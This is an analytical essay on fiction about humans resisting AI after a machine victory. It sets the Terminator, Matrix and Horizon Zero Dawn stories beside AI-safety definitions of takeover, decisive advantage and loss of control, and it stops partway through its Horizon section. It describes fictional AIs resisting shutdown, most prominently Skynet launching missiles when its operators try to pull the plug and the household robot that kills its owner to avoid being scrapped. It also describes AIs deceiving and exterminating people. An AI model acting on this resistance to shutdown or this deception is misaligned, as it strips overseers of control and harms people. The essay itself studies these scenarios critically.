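# Human resistance after a machine victory: what post-apocalyptic AI fiction shows and whether it could happen

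## The setting and the three questions it raises

Many science fiction stories about hostile machines begin after the machines have won. A war or massacre has already killed most of humanity, and the plot follows survivors who keep fighting. The best-known example is James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer, Skynet, starts a nuclear war and then uses an army of robots to hunt the survivors, who fight back for decades. In Lana and Lilly Wachowski's film *The Matrix* (1999), machines won a war long ago and keep most people asleep in a simulated world, while a small group of escapees resists. The video game *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017) takes place centuries after a swarm of self-copying war machines stripped the Earth of life, and a new human population must deal with what the swarm left behind.

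Stories of machine revolt are older than this setting. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, from which the word "robot" comes, artificial workers slaughter most of humanity during the play. The later works are *post-defeat* stories, in which the slaughter is backstory and the plot covers what happens afterward.

Because of that choice, the machines beat governments, armies and nuclear powers quickly, often within days, but then spend years failing to finish off people who live in tunnels and scavenge for food. Every story in this setting needs some reason for this drop in effectiveness, and writers may choose it more for drama than because of any view about machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "good-story bias" for the tendency to find a future more plausible because it would make a good story.

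### What counts as a takeover

Academic writers use "AI takeover" for roughly the event that these stories skip. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) describes it as AI systems seizing power in a way that leads to human disempowerment. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt defines it more exactly as misaligned AIs "seizing effectively all power", meaning all the power of civilisations that began on Earth. He calls AIs *misaligned* if they go egregiously against their developers' intentions and no other group of humans controls them.

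The definition excludes several cases. A dictator who conquers the world with obedient robots has not caused an AI takeover, because a human still gives the orders. AIs that acquire everything by trading with people and largely keeping their side of the deals have not taken over either. Greenblatt also excludes futures in which digital descendants of humans, such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable share of the power.

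The definition doesn't mention killing. Redwood Research treats deaths separately, and Greenblatt guesses that about a quarter of takeovers would lead to literal human extinction. He counts humanity as extinct only if the takeover causes every human to be dead within 300 years. He also counts as dead anyone the AI has rewired, without informed consent, into someone extremely different, but not people who willingly have their minds copied into software.

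Some forecasters instead count humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain. By that definition, humanity would be extinct even if four thousand fighters survived in a mountain bunker, though by Greenblatt's it would not. An intermediate definition fits this subject best, in which *extinction* means the death of every human, or of so many that the species cannot recover.

### Surviving, fighting and winning

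Stories set after a human defeat tend to answer three questions at once: whether anyone survives, whether the survivors can organise and fight, and whether they can win. A film that opens with a band of armed survivors has answered the first question and most of the second before the audience has thought about either.

Survival may require only luck, a remote island, or machines with too little reason to hunt down the last people. *Resistance*, meaning organised fighting or sabotage against the machines in power, requires people who can find one another, communicate secretly, and get food and working weapons. If it lasts, it becomes an *insurgency*, a long armed struggle by a weaker side, usually from hiding, against a government or occupier. Insurgents generally look for a *sanctuary*, a place beyond the enemy's reach where they can rest, train and resupply. Whether a sanctuary would exist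 on a planet that AIs control is much less clear than whether some people would survive.

A resistance's chance of winning depends heavily on the kind of AI it faces. It might have to outwit a *superintelligence*, the usual word for an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, including strategy and research. The AI might also be *self-sufficient*, able to keep its power stations, chip factories and other plants running without human labour. If it were not, survivors could resist by refusing to work. The machines of *The Matrix* are an unusual case of dependence, since they draw their energy from human bodies.

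Because dead people cannot fight, and people who cannot fight cannot win by fighting, the probabilities fall in order:

P(survivors win by resistance) ≤ P(survivors can resist) ≤ P(anyone survives)

So an estimate of the chance that anyone survives sets only an upper limit on the other two chances. A 75% chance of survival is compatible with a 50% chance of resistance or with a chance close to zero. The inequality also applies only to victory *by resistance*. People might get the planet back because the machines break down or destroy one another, much as bacteria kill the Martians in H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*. We could learn about the machines' weaknesses from such a recovery, but very little about the strength of the human fighters.

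The three questions get different answers in the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), where nearly everyone survives but resistance is brief, feeble and unsuccessful. An American defence computer, Colossus, joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and takes control of the world to end war. Its creators organise in secret to regain control, but Colossus watches them do it and then kills enough people to compel obedience. Greenblatt mentions a bleaker possibility outside fiction, in which an AI with a very slight wish to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. Those people would have survived, but it is hard to see how they could fight back.

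### The trap in the word "decisive"

Writers on AI risk often call a takeover, or the advantage behind it, *decisive*. The usage goes back to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the effective altruism site EA Forum, defines the phrase as enough superiority for an agent to achieve complete world domination. The entry adds that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the agent's situation, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

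An advantage in this sense is a position at a particular time, and an agent can hold it without using it. If a technology can be sufficient in one century and insufficient in another, an advantage large enough to win the world may not be large enough to keep it.

In a *decisive takeover*, AI systems go beyond having an advantage and seize effectively all power, so that no human group can block or dislodge them. This could mean that no group can do so now, or that none ever will be able to.

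If "decisive" means permanent, then by definition humans cannot reverse a decisive takeover, whatever the evidence shows. If survivors overthrow the machines after thirty years, the takeover was not decisive, however much destruction it caused. Skynet loses its war, so by this standard it never achieves a decisive takeover, and *The Terminator* cannot be an example of humans recovering from one.

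The trap also works in the other direction. Someone might argue that AIs have taken over, so the takeover was decisive, so resistance is pointless. The first step could be an observation, and the last follows from the definition of "decisive". The difficult step is the middle one, which needs evidence about what the machines can do, what they depend on, and what the survivors have left.

Even if "decisive" means permanent, three things remain open. People might or might not survive. They might keep fighting for a long time without any prospect of success, as some real insurgents have. And a particular takeover might only have looked decisive, which would be hard to judge at the time, perhaps for either side. For comparison, people still disagree about whether the United States could have used its monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 to dominate the world, and nobody can check because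 it never tried.

The broader policy term "loss of control" is ambiguous in the same way. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions and found that they disagree about whether humans could regain control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". On a broad reading, this already happens whenever a model cheats on a test. The definition in the International AI Safety Report, produced by an international group of experts, requires "no clear path to regaining control", which excludes everything on the market when Stix and colleagues wrote.

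Their remedy is to score each scenario on two scales. *Severity* is how many people the event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means stopping further damage without having to undo what has already happened. They sort scenarios into mild deviations, "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain at great cost, and "strict" loss of control, which is maximally severe and permanent. Skynet's war would presumably count as bounded if the survivors win, though that is a strange label for an event that kills billions of people.

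The two scales help with post-defeat stories because severity and persistence differ in them. In *The Terminator*, the severity is enormous but the persistence is less than total. *Colossus* has few deaths and a regime that nobody can remove. The report's chart cannot show either a humanity that is nearly destroyed and recovers or one that lives on without power. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The team used the cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so each scenario scores the same on both. They defend this as a fair approximation for the 12 scenarios, while granting that the two measures can differ in general. They also left out human disempowerment because of its uncertain nature.

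### What a story can supply

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) is the standard argument against treating the films as even weak evidence about how a machine war would go. Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, first named the fallacy in a 2003 talk. *Generalization from fictional evidence*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, defines it as drawing real-world conclusions from statements "invented and selected for the purpose of writing fiction".

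Yudkowsky's main point is that stories "don't use probability distributions". A forecaster can spread belief over many outcomes and admit ignorance about the rest, but a novelist has to choose one. In his parody, a hero boarding an alien ship carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% probability and a black discus with 45% probability, with the last 5% spread over outcomes too minor to list. Nobody could enjoy a whole novel like this, so novelists commit to a single version of every detail.

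Each further condition that a story depends on can only lower its probability, although in a film each further detail tends to make the plot feel more real. Suppose that the machines have taken over, and that a story then needs four more things to be true: some people survive, they coordinate, the machines have a weak point that a small force can reach, and the force gets there before the machines find it. If each condition has an even chance of being true when the earlier ones hold, the probability of all four is one in sixteen, or about 6%. The even chances are invented and are not evidence about real AI.

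Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds in favour of a claim. He calls the idea that AIs will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, a "100-bit proposition". The number is a figure of speech, but the arithmetic is sound. A claim that specific starts at odds of about one to 2<sup>100</sup> and needs some 98 bits of evidence to reach odds of roughly one to four, where it deserves discussion as a real possibility. Someone who opens the conversation with "will it be like *The Matrix*?" is raising the scenario without any of that evidence.

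This argument shows that any particular story is improbable, but not that a human victory is improbable in general. The chance that humans win somehow is the sum of the chances of all the ways they could win, including those nobody has filmed. Showing that the plot of *The Terminator* could not happen rules out only one of an unknown number of routes.

A story can offer a coherent account of how survivors might hurt a victorious AI. This is a fair reply to the claim that they could not conceivably do so, provided that the mechanism would work outside the story. That condition matters because an author can simply decree that the enemy has a weak point. A vivid case also lets people examine what the machines overlooked and whether a real system would overlook it.

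It is easy to slip from examining a fictional case to citing it as evidence. Yudkowsky admits to doing this in a discussion of brain implants. Someone mentioned a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* who has advanced implants but does not seem especially powerful. Yudkowsky answered indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about a fictional character as if he were real.

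Serious writing about AI risk has a version of the same problem. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and one of its three parts is entirely a story about a fictional AI, Sable. The critical essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that the book relies on vague theoretical arguments and illustrates them with parables where one would expect evidence. This criticism is fair to the extent that Sable's story has to support the book's title. The title comes close to claiming that an AI would win every time, and a story can show only one way it might win.

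Evidence on survival, resistance and victory therefore has to come from several indirect sources, since no AI has ever taken over the world. Films and games supply possible mechanisms, and their makers' accounts explain why they chose them. AI risk researchers offer arguments about what a victorious AI could do and would need. Some have also written detailed forecasts, but each follows a single storyline, as fiction does, even when its authors attach probabilities. Numerical estimates of the death toll also exist, but they are based on judgement rather than measurement. Only the wars of defeated peoples against occupiers involve resistance that really happened, and every occupier in them was human.

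## The Terminator: how a beaten humanity comes to win

In the first two *Terminator* films, both by James Cameron, humanity loses one war against a machine and then wins another, but the audience sees little of either. Most of what viewers know comes from two characters who arrive from 2029. Kyle Reese, a resistance soldier, describes the war in *The Terminator* (1984). A reprogrammed T-800, a killer robot with living human skin, explains how the war began in *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991).

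### The war in the characters' words

In the fourth draft of the first *Terminator* screenplay (Cameron, 1983), Reese tells Sarah Connor about the war while they hide in a parked car from the robot that has come to kill her. The finished film keeps the speech almost word for word, judging by the transcript in *Skynet Work Camp*, a fan encyclopedia entry on Fandom. Reese says that Skynet came to see all people as a threat and "decided our fate in a microsecond: extermination". A nuclear war followed, and the survivors did not know who had started it. Reese grew up in the ruins, starving and hiding from Hunter-Killers (H-Ks), patrol machines built in automated factories. He says that the machines sent most survivors to camps for "orderly disposal" and kept a few alive to load the bodies.

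In the second film, the T-800 describes how the war begins. The United States removes human decisions from its strategic defence and puts Skynet online on 4 August 1997. Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August, and its operators panic and try to pull the plug. It responds by launching missiles at Russia. John Connor, Sarah's young son, objects that the Russians are friends now, and the T-800 explains that Skynet knows Russia's counter-attack "will eliminate its enemies over here", meaning the Americans trying to switch it off.

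Skynet's cleverest move in either film is to start a nuclear war, which takes no robots. It fires the American missiles it controls at Russia and relies on Russian officers to retaliate as they have trained to do. Sarah says in her narration that three billion people died. The real world had about 5.9 billion people in 1997, so roughly half of humanity would have survived the day. Reese says that people came very close to "going out forever". If he's right, the camps, the hunger and the H-Ks killed about as many people as the missiles did.

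| Date in the story | Event | How the audience learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 1997 | Skynet takes charge of American strategic defence | The T-800 describes it (1991) |
| 29 August 1997 | Skynet resists shutdown and starts a nuclear war | The T-800's account, Sarah's narration and her nightmare (1991) |
| Undated | Skynet's factories build H-Ks, and survivors go to the camps | Reese describes it (1984) |
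| 2021 to 2029 | Reese serves under a commander named Perry, then under the adult John Connor | Reese tells a police psychologist (1984) |
| 2029 | The resistance smashes Skynet's defence grid and captures its time machine | Reese tells the psychologist (1984) |

The 1984 film shows 2029 only briefly. Dirks, in *Greatest Film Scenes and Moments*, mentions an opening in the ruins of Los Angeles and a short flash-forward while Reese waits at a construction site. The longest scene of the future comes as Sarah falls asleep listening to Reese. Filmsite's *The Terminator (1984)* describes an underground shelter where children starve and people catch rats for food, until a single Terminator gets in and kills scores of them. The second film opens on a battlefield, and Screenplay How To's *Terminator 2 Analysis* places Sarah's narration over it about two minutes in. The story then moves to the 1990s,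 and the nuclear strike appears only in Sarah's nightmare.

Viewers of the 1984 film hear about the victory secondhand, from Reese in police custody. The psychologist, Dr Silberman, asks him why Skynet didn't kill Connor in 2029. Reese answers that "we'd won" and that killing Connor then would have made no difference. In the draft he adds that the resistance had captured Skynet's mainframes. Silberman concludes that Reese is "a loon".

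### What later entries put on screen

*Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003) ends as the missiles launch. *Terminator Salvation* (2009) is set during the war itself, mostly in 2018, when, according to Greatest Films, older T-600 foot soldiers roam the wasteland fighting the few remaining resistance forces. These forces are better equipped than the ragged bands Reese remembers, with aircraft, radio and a headquarters aboard a submarine.

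*Salvation* adds a Skynet that can deceive. It leaks a signal that supposedly shuts down its machines, and the resistance commanders prepare to use it to cover an attack. The signal instead leads an H-K to their submarine, which kills them all. Most of the fighters survive because they obey John Connor's broadcast plea to stand down. Skynet's trap therefore leaves the resistance with a better leader. Connor then destroys the machines' San Francisco base, but most of Skynet's worldwide network remains intact.

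*Terminator Genisys* (2015) opens with the final assault of 2029. A Skynet from another timeline then spoils the victory by turning Connor into a machine. The animated series *Terminator Zero* (2024) moves between a future war in 2022 and Tokyo in 1997, where a scientist builds a rival AI, Kokoro, to oppose Skynet. If people need a friendly AI to hold off a hostile one, their survival depends on whether that AI stays friendly, and it is harder to say that they resisted at all.

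The game *Terminator: Resistance* (2019) gives the most detail about the camps. In Fandom's summary, Skynet fills a camp to capacity before it starts killing there, and spares people who are useful to it. It keeps a doctor, Erin, alive to assist with experiments on prisoners, and probably keeps her husband alive to make her cooperate. The couple escape under a pile of corpses that other prisoners dump outside the fence, not knowing that anyone in it is alive.

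### Why anyone is left to fight

The resistance has decades to grow because Skynet's first strike leaves many people alive and wrecks much of what Skynet needs. Skynet then imprisons some survivors and hunts the rest with machines that have to find them first.

Cameron assumes that some people survive the nuclear war. How many would survive a real one is a separate question. In the story, Skynet seems to have no second nuclear attack ready, and no character mentions one.

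Skynet's lack of industry is a harder problem. On the first morning it has missiles and, according to the T-800, a fleet of unmanned stealth bombers, but nothing that can mine ore or repair a power line. The counter-attack that saves it from its operators also destroys American cities and many of the factories and power stations it will need. Reese mentions automated factories without explaining who built the first one. In *Terminator 3*, Skynet at least begins with some robots, because it seizes the prototypes at the military laboratory that houses it. The Skynet of 1997 is not a self-sufficient AI as defined earlier, and the films never explain how it survives the first winter on equipment that somebody would normally have to maintain.

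The bombs also destroyed most records, according to Reese, so Skynet knows only the name of Connor's mother and the city where she lived. Its assassin therefore has to work through every Sarah Connor in the Los Angeles telephone directory. But Skynet was "hooked into everything" before the war, so it could have copied driving-licence databases first.

Prisoners might make up for the missing robots, but the only job that Reese mentions is loading bodies. Shmoop's *Technology Modernization Quotes*, a study guide, questions why the machines would keep people alive for this instead of building a machine to do it, and Reese doesn't explain. The camps are also dangerous for Skynet because they gather people in one place, give them a strong reason to fight, and keep them alive long enough for someone to free them. Reese says that Connor taught people "to storm the wire of the camps". According to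 Fandom's chronology of the television series *The Sarah Connor Chronicles*, Connor and Reese are in the same Los Angeles camp in 2015 and don't escape until 2021. Skynet makes a similar mistake in *Salvation*, where it captures the young Reese, who is at the top of its kill list, and keeps him alive as bait for Connor.

People outside the camps hide underground by day and move at night, although the H-Ks can see in infrared. Reese thinks the H-Ks are "not too bright" and says that Connor taught his soldiers how to destroy them. Skynet responds with infiltrators, robots that look human enough to walk into a shelter. The 600 series has rubber skin and is easy to spot. The later model sweats and has bad breath, so the sentries rely on dogs to detect it.

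The longer cut of *Terminator 2* suggests why Skynet's soldiers are so much less intelligent than Skynet. The T-800 explains that Skynet switches off its machines' ability to learn when it sends them out alone, and Sarah takes this to mean that Skynet doesn't want them thinking too much. *Terminator 2 in 3D reminds us what we've still to learn*, a Conversation article rating the film's technology, judges the learning T-800 "highly plausible". The restriction makes some sense for an AI that turned on its own makers, but it also means a trick that fools one H-K may well fool the next.

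### What John Connor knows

Reese credits Connor with the victory. By his account, people were hiding or dying in camps before Connor "brought us back from the brink". Connor could do this because his mother had taught him to fight and organise from childhood, while they were in hiding before the war. She knew the war was coming because Reese had told her.

Reese tells Sarah Connor that a defence computer called Skynet will start the war. He explains how its patrols see and how to recognise its infiltrators, and he teaches her to make explosives. The T-800 later gives her the date and minute when Skynet will become self-aware. According to Fandom's plot summary of *Terminator 2*, she takes up with military men so that John will learn from them, and a friend in the desert keeps a cache of weapons for the two of them. When the missiles fall, most survivors don't know who attacked them, but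 John knows the enemy's name, has had years to prepare, and has reason to believe that he will win.

Deep Focus Review's *The Definitives* points out the paradox that John exists only because he later sends his own father, Reese, back in time. The resistance's military knowledge is circular in the same way. John teaches Reese how to fight the machines, Reese tells Sarah, and Sarah teaches John as he grows up. Nobody in this loop had to learn the H-Ks' weak points by losing people to them, as a real resistance would.

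Skynet sends its assassin back in time when it has already lost the war, and John Connor sends Reese after it. If Skynet had not done this, Connor would never have been born. In the second film, Cyberdyne, the company that builds Skynet, bases its research on the wreckage of the first Terminator, so the assassin's journey also helps to create Skynet.

It is hard to say how much of the victory depends on time travel, because the films treat time in two ways. The 1984 film mostly suggests that history is a closed loop. In that case, there was never a war in which Connor lacked foreknowledge, and how one would have gone is a question outside the story. But Connor's message to his mother says that "the future is not set", and the second film treats this as true. On that view, people might once have won a first war with no warning from the future, but neither film describes it.

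The best evidence in the story is Reese's memory of the time before Connor. People survived, but they were losing, and he believes they were close to extinction. Reese is biased, though. He tells Sarah that he would die for John, and soldiers often give a beloved commander too much credit. Some of his other remarks suggest a larger movement. He served for six years under Perry in a unit called the 132nd before he joined Connor's own troops. If the number means what it would in an ordinary army, the resistance had many units.

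Several of the methods he describes don't require foreknowledge either. Anyone might learn that dogs bark at Terminators, or that it is safer to move at night. So even without foreknowledge, the first film's war plausibly still has survivors, some of whom fight. But smashing Skynet's defence grid depends on Connor, who depends on the time machine.

The sequels keep this arrangement even when they replace the machine and the saviour. In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), Skynet no longer exists and John Connor is dead, but another military AI, Legion, is going to destroy civilisation. The future resistance leader is now Dani Ramos, a young woman who still gets advance warning of the war and begins training for it with Sarah.

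Victory also requires Skynet to be something that soldiers can capture or blow up. The draft's mainframes and the defence grid both fit this description. In *Terminator 3*, Connor goes looking for Skynet's core and finds that it has none, because Skynet is now software on computers all over the world. In the comic *The Terminator: Tempest*, the resistance destroys Skynet's master control in 2029 and expects its forces to collapse, but the separate complexes fight on because they need no leader and have no way to surrender.

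### Objections to Skynet's methods

Scientists have complained about the *Terminator* films for years, but some of their complaints concern how a hostile AI might arise, not how long people could hold out against it once it had won. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has said the films don't fit current understanding of how people build AI systems. The physicist David Deutsch has played down self-awareness, which turns Skynet murderous, as only one of the many things a generally intelligent machine could understand.

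In a 2015 question-and-answer session on Reddit, a teacher asked Stephen Hawking how to handle students who always brought up *The Terminator*. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," Hawking replied. He compared humans to ants whose hill is about to be flooded by a hydroelectric project, even though the engineer has nothing against ants.

The absence of malice alone could make human survival either longer or shorter. An indifferent machine might never send H-Ks into the ruins, and people could live there for as long as it had no use for the place. It might also kill everyone there as a side effect of some other project. Even in the better case, people would be safe because they were unimportant to the machine. If they began to blow up factories, they would become a problem for it to solve, and the competence Hawking warned about would then threaten them.

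Critics also say that an advanced AI would not use walking, shooting robots to wipe out humanity, since a germ, or perhaps molecule-sized machines, would be more efficient. This is partly unfair to Cameron. In his draft, tracked H-Ks and aerial patrols do the ordinary killing, and the human-looking Terminators appear late, to get past sentries. The complaint is fairer about *Salvation*, where T-600s serve as infantry.

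Of all the objections, this one bears most directly on how long the fighting could last, because nearly everything that protects Reese's people, including tunnels, dogs and night marches, is a defence against an enemy that has to find them. An engineered disease would spread from person to person without Skynet knowing where anyone was, and crowded shelters would help it spread. The resistance can also ambush robots and, with luck, salvage them, which it couldn't do with a disease.

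Neither of Cameron's films explains why Skynet never tries a disease. As a missile computer, it might not know how to make a plague in 1997, but by 2029 it can grow living human tissue, complete with blood and sweat, over a metal skeleton, and it has invented a time machine.

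## The Matrix and Horizon Zero Dawn: resistance that is permitted or hopeless

Skynet leaves people alive in the ruins for decades, and Cameron's films never give a good reason for it. In the Wachowskis' *Matrix* films, the machines want people alive and have a use even for the rebels. In Guerrilla Games' video game *Horizon Zero Dawn*, the machines kill everyone.

### How humanity lost in *The Matrix*

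In the 1999 film, Morpheus, a rebel captain, tells the hacker Neo about the war soon after the rebels wake Neo from the Matrix, a simulation of life in 1999. Morpheus admits that his side has "only bits and pieces of information". In Scraps from the Loft's transcript of the film, *The Matrix (1999)*, he says that people built an AI early in the twenty-first century and that it "spawned an entire race of machines". The rebels don't know who attacked first, but they know that humans darkened the sky, hoping to cut off the machines' solar power. The machines turned to human bodies for energy instead. They now grow people in fields of pods, feed them on the liquefied dead, and occupy their minds with the simulation. Morpheus puts the real date near 2199.

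*The Second Renaissance*, a two-part short in the animated anthology *The Animatrix* (2003), tells the story of the war. In 2090 a household robot called B1-66ER kills its owner, who was planning to scrap it, and tells the court that it did not want to die. The court condemns it, riots follow, and governments destroy millions of robots. The surviving robots build their own country, Zero One, in the desert. According to the fan encyclopedia Matrix Wiki's entry *The Second Renaissance*, Zero One takes over most of the world's manufacturing while human economies collapse. It asks to join the United Nations, which refuses.

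In 2148 human governments attack Zero One with nuclear weapons. The robots survive heat and radiation that would kill people, and they take one territory after another. Human commanders then black out the sky in Operation Dark Storm while attacking on the ground. According to *The Second Renaissance* on the fan site Cyberpunk Matrix, the humans do well until the machines bring in new robots shaped more like insects and squid than people. The last human leaders surrender at the UN in New York, where the machines' envoy signs the terms and then sets off a nuclear bomb that kills them. By then the machines have killed most of humanity, and they build the Matrix to keep the rest quiet.

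So this is a slow defeat, with 58 years between the robot's first killing and the nuclear attack. Zero One also starts its war with the thing that Skynet lacks on the first morning, which is industry. It runs much of the world's manufacturing before anyone drops a bomb, and its only obvious weakness is its need for sunlight. The humans correctly identify that weakness and attack it about as hard as anyone could. They still lose, because the machines find another source of energy before the old one's loss can stop them. (The short also shows humans striking first, which Morpheus says nobody knows. Perhaps he has never looked in Zion's archives, where the narrator keeps the story.)

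The new source of energy doesn't make sense physically. Morpheus mentions "25,000 BTUs of body heat" without saying over what period. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts, so producing that much would take about three days, and the adult would have to eat at least as much energy in food. Feeding the dead to the living can't make up the difference, since a corpse holds only a fraction of the energy the person ate. Morpheus adds that the machines combine body heat with "a form of fusion", which could presumably power their world without people. Viewers still have to accept the premise, because Zion's existence depends on it.

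### What the Architect tells Neo

Zion is the last human city, deep underground where the Earth is still warm. Its crews fly hovercraft through old tunnels, broadcast a pirate signal into the Matrix, and free people from it a few at a time. Inside the simulation they face Agents, programs that police it and can take over the body of anyone still connected, so any bystander may become one.

Recruiting is difficult too. Skynet's camps give every prisoner a reason to revolt, but the prisoners of the Matrix have jobs, eat in restaurants and mostly don't know they are prisoners. Morpheus's crew has a rule against freeing anyone past a certain age, because older minds have trouble letting go of the simulated world. One crew member, Cypher, knows the truth and still betrays the others in return for a comfortable life back inside.

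A prophecy keeps the rebels going. A man born inside the Matrix had the power to change it and freed the first rebels. After his death, a seer called the Oracle foretold that he would return, destroy the Matrix and end the war. Morpheus believes that Neo is this man, whom the rebels call the One.

In *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), Neo reaches the Architect, the program that designed the Matrix, and learns that the prophecy is part of the machines' system of control. The Architect tells him that Zion is about to fall and that this will be, as IMDb quotes the line, "the sixth time we have destroyed it".

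The reason goes back to the early versions of the simulation. Agent Smith, the chief Agent in the first film, tells Morpheus that the machines originally built a perfect world and that its prisoners rejected it and died in huge numbers. Later the machines found that about 99% of people would accept the Matrix if they had a choice, even one that they were barely aware of. The remaining 1% reject it, and if the machines did nothing about them, the whole system would eventually crash and kill everyone connected. The Matrix 101, a fan guide, sets out how the machines deal with this:

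1. People who reject the Matrix leave it and gather in Zion.
2. Zion grows and the war intensifies, until the rebels find the One.
3. The prophecy leads him to the Source, the machines' central computer.
4. The machines destroy Zion and everyone in it.
5. The One picks 23 people from the Matrix to build a new Zion, and they have no idea that there was an old one.

If the One refuses the machines' bargain, the Matrix crashes and kills its prisoners, and because the machines destroy Zion too, humanity goes extinct. The five Ones before Neo accepted. This Is Barry, a film blog, says the new Zion's founders are sixteen women and seven men, and describes the scheme as a way to gather the rebels in one place and then kill them.

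Earlier in the same film, Morpheus tells a cheering crowd in Zion that they have fought the machines for a hundred years and are still here. He takes this as proof that the machines can't beat them, but the machines let the city stand for about a century before they destroy it. If earlier versions of Zion lasted as long, the real date is hundreds of years later than Morpheus thinks. The length of a resistance is weak evidence of its strength unless we also know how hard the other side has tried to end it.

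The machines can drill down to Zion, the humans' apparent sanctuary, whenever they like. The first film doesn't quite fit with this. Smith tortures Morpheus for Zion's access codes, and in Scott Manning's *Smith Interrogates Morpheus Transcript* he says "I have to get inside Zion". The machines have already destroyed the city five times, so they shouldn't need the codes. Smith may not have known about the earlier cities, or he may have wanted Zion destroyed early, since he loathes the Matrix and believes he can leave once the city is gone. The Wachowskis may also have changed their minds between films.

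### Whether the machines need people

Neo objects that the machines would never let humanity die out, because they need human beings to survive. The Architect replies, as quoted in Fandom's *Architect*, "There are levels of survival we are prepared to accept." An entry on TV Tropes, a wiki of storytelling devices, takes the scene to mean that there was never really a war, since the machines could have wiped out Zion at any time. The reply also undermines the premise that the machines use people as a power source, because if they can get by without people, it is hard to see why they go to so much trouble to keep them.

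The Architect has a motive to exaggerate, though, because he needs Neo to accept the bargain, and his threat works only if Neo believes the machines would carry it out. The fourth film, *The Matrix Resurrections* (2021), suggests that human bodies matter a great deal to the machines, since they fight one another when the supply runs short. The most natural reading is that the machines could survive without people but would be much worse off.

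Zion lasts because the machines get most of their energy from captives, and letting the few difficult captives go does them less harm than having them crash the system. With another source of energy, the machines would have no pods and no reason to let anybody build a city. Even so, no single resistance survives for long. Each one ends in a massacre, and the next begins with 23 strangers who inherit none of its experience.

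### The truce and how it ended

Neo rejects the bargain. In *The Matrix Revolutions* (2003), Sentinels, the machines' squid-like hunters, invade Zion's dock. The crew of a returning hovercraft sets off an electromagnetic pulse that disables every Sentinel there but also knocks out the city's remaining defences. Zion has lost militarily, and the survivors retreat to wait for the next wave, which they expect to be the last.

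By this point Agent Smith threatens the machines' world as well. Neo destroyed him at the end of the first film, but he came back outside the system's control, able to copy himself over other people and programs, and he has now taken over everyone in the Matrix. Neo travels to the machines' city and offers to stop him in exchange for peace, and their leader agrees. Neo then lets Smith absorb him, and the machines send a surge of energy through Neo's body that destroys every copy of Smith. The Sentinels leave Zion, and the Architect promises the Oracle that he will free any human who wants to leave the Matrix, implying that machines keep their word better than humans do.

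The machines agree to peace because Neo can offer them Smith's defeat, which they need, and not because Zion's soldiers force them to. Neo can make this offer only because of an accident in his earlier fight with Smith. The soldiers do help by keeping some of the city alive until he can make it. But once Smith is gone, Neo's side has no leverage left to enforce the truce.

In *Resurrections*, set some sixty years later, the peace has broken down because its terms let people leave the Matrix. So many chose to leave that the machines ran short of power and fought a civil war over what was left. According to This Is Barry's *The Matrix Resurrections Explained Plot and Ending*, Morpheus trusted the peace and ignored a warning from the Oracle. Zion was destroyed and he died. A new program, the Analyst, took charge of a new Matrix, in which the Oracle and the Architect were purged.

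Niobe, another of Zion's captains, lived through all this and now leads a new city, Io. Some machines sided with the humans and helped build it. Io is probably the safest home free people have in the series, partly because these machines live there too.

### The Faro swarm

The war in *Horizon Zero Dawn* takes place in the 2060s, a thousand years before the events the player controls. According to a recap from the game's publisher, PlayStation, Ted Faro's company, Faro Automated Solutions, develops a line of war robots. The robots can build more of themselves and run on biological matter, so they can keep fighting where no supplies reach them. Then a glitch causes one swarm to stop obeying commands, and nobody can switch the robots off because the company built no override.

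The two features reinforce each other, because the robots consume plants, animals and people for fuel and use it to build more robots, which consume more. In PlayStation Blog's *Horizon Forbidden West Burning Shores expansion turns one*, Misja Baas, an art director at Guerrilla, describes the largest model, the Horus, as a giant that bores into bunkers and flattens whole cities while it produces smaller robots to fight on the ground.

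Brave defenders don't help much against an enemy like this. Suppose, for illustration, that the swarm doubles every month, and that soldiers destroy a fraction *k* of the robots each month before the rest copy themselves. Next month's swarm is then 2(1 − *k*) times the size of this month's, so it shrinks only if *k* is more than one half. Destroying 40% of all the robots in the world every month would be an extraordinary feat, but the swarm would still grow by 20% a month and be about nine times as large after a year. The real position would be worse, because the army would lose soldiers and factories all year, while the swarm would run short only when it had almost nothing living left to eat.

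The swarm is a runaway weapon, and nothing in the story suggests that it can plan. Skynet sets traps, keeps a list of people to kill, and takes prisoners. The Faro robots keep refuelling, copying themselves and destroying whatever resists, and nobody is left who can order them to stop. This removes most of the openings that rebels have in the other stories. The swarm has no leader to kill and no internal rivals to ally with, and someone like Neo would have nothing to offer it.

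The swarm is also an awkward case of a decisive takeover, because it doesn't rule anything and "seizing power" seems the wrong description of a machine that consumes forests. But no human group can block or dislodge it, which is the part of the definition that matters for resistance.

### Enduring Victory

Faro begs Elisabet Sobeck, a roboticist who used to work for him, to find a way to stop the swarm. She concludes that nobody can stop it in time, because breaking the robots' codes would take far longer than the robots need to strip the planet. Her plan, Project Zero Dawn, is to build an AI called GAIA that will shut the robots down after everyone is dead and then bring life back.

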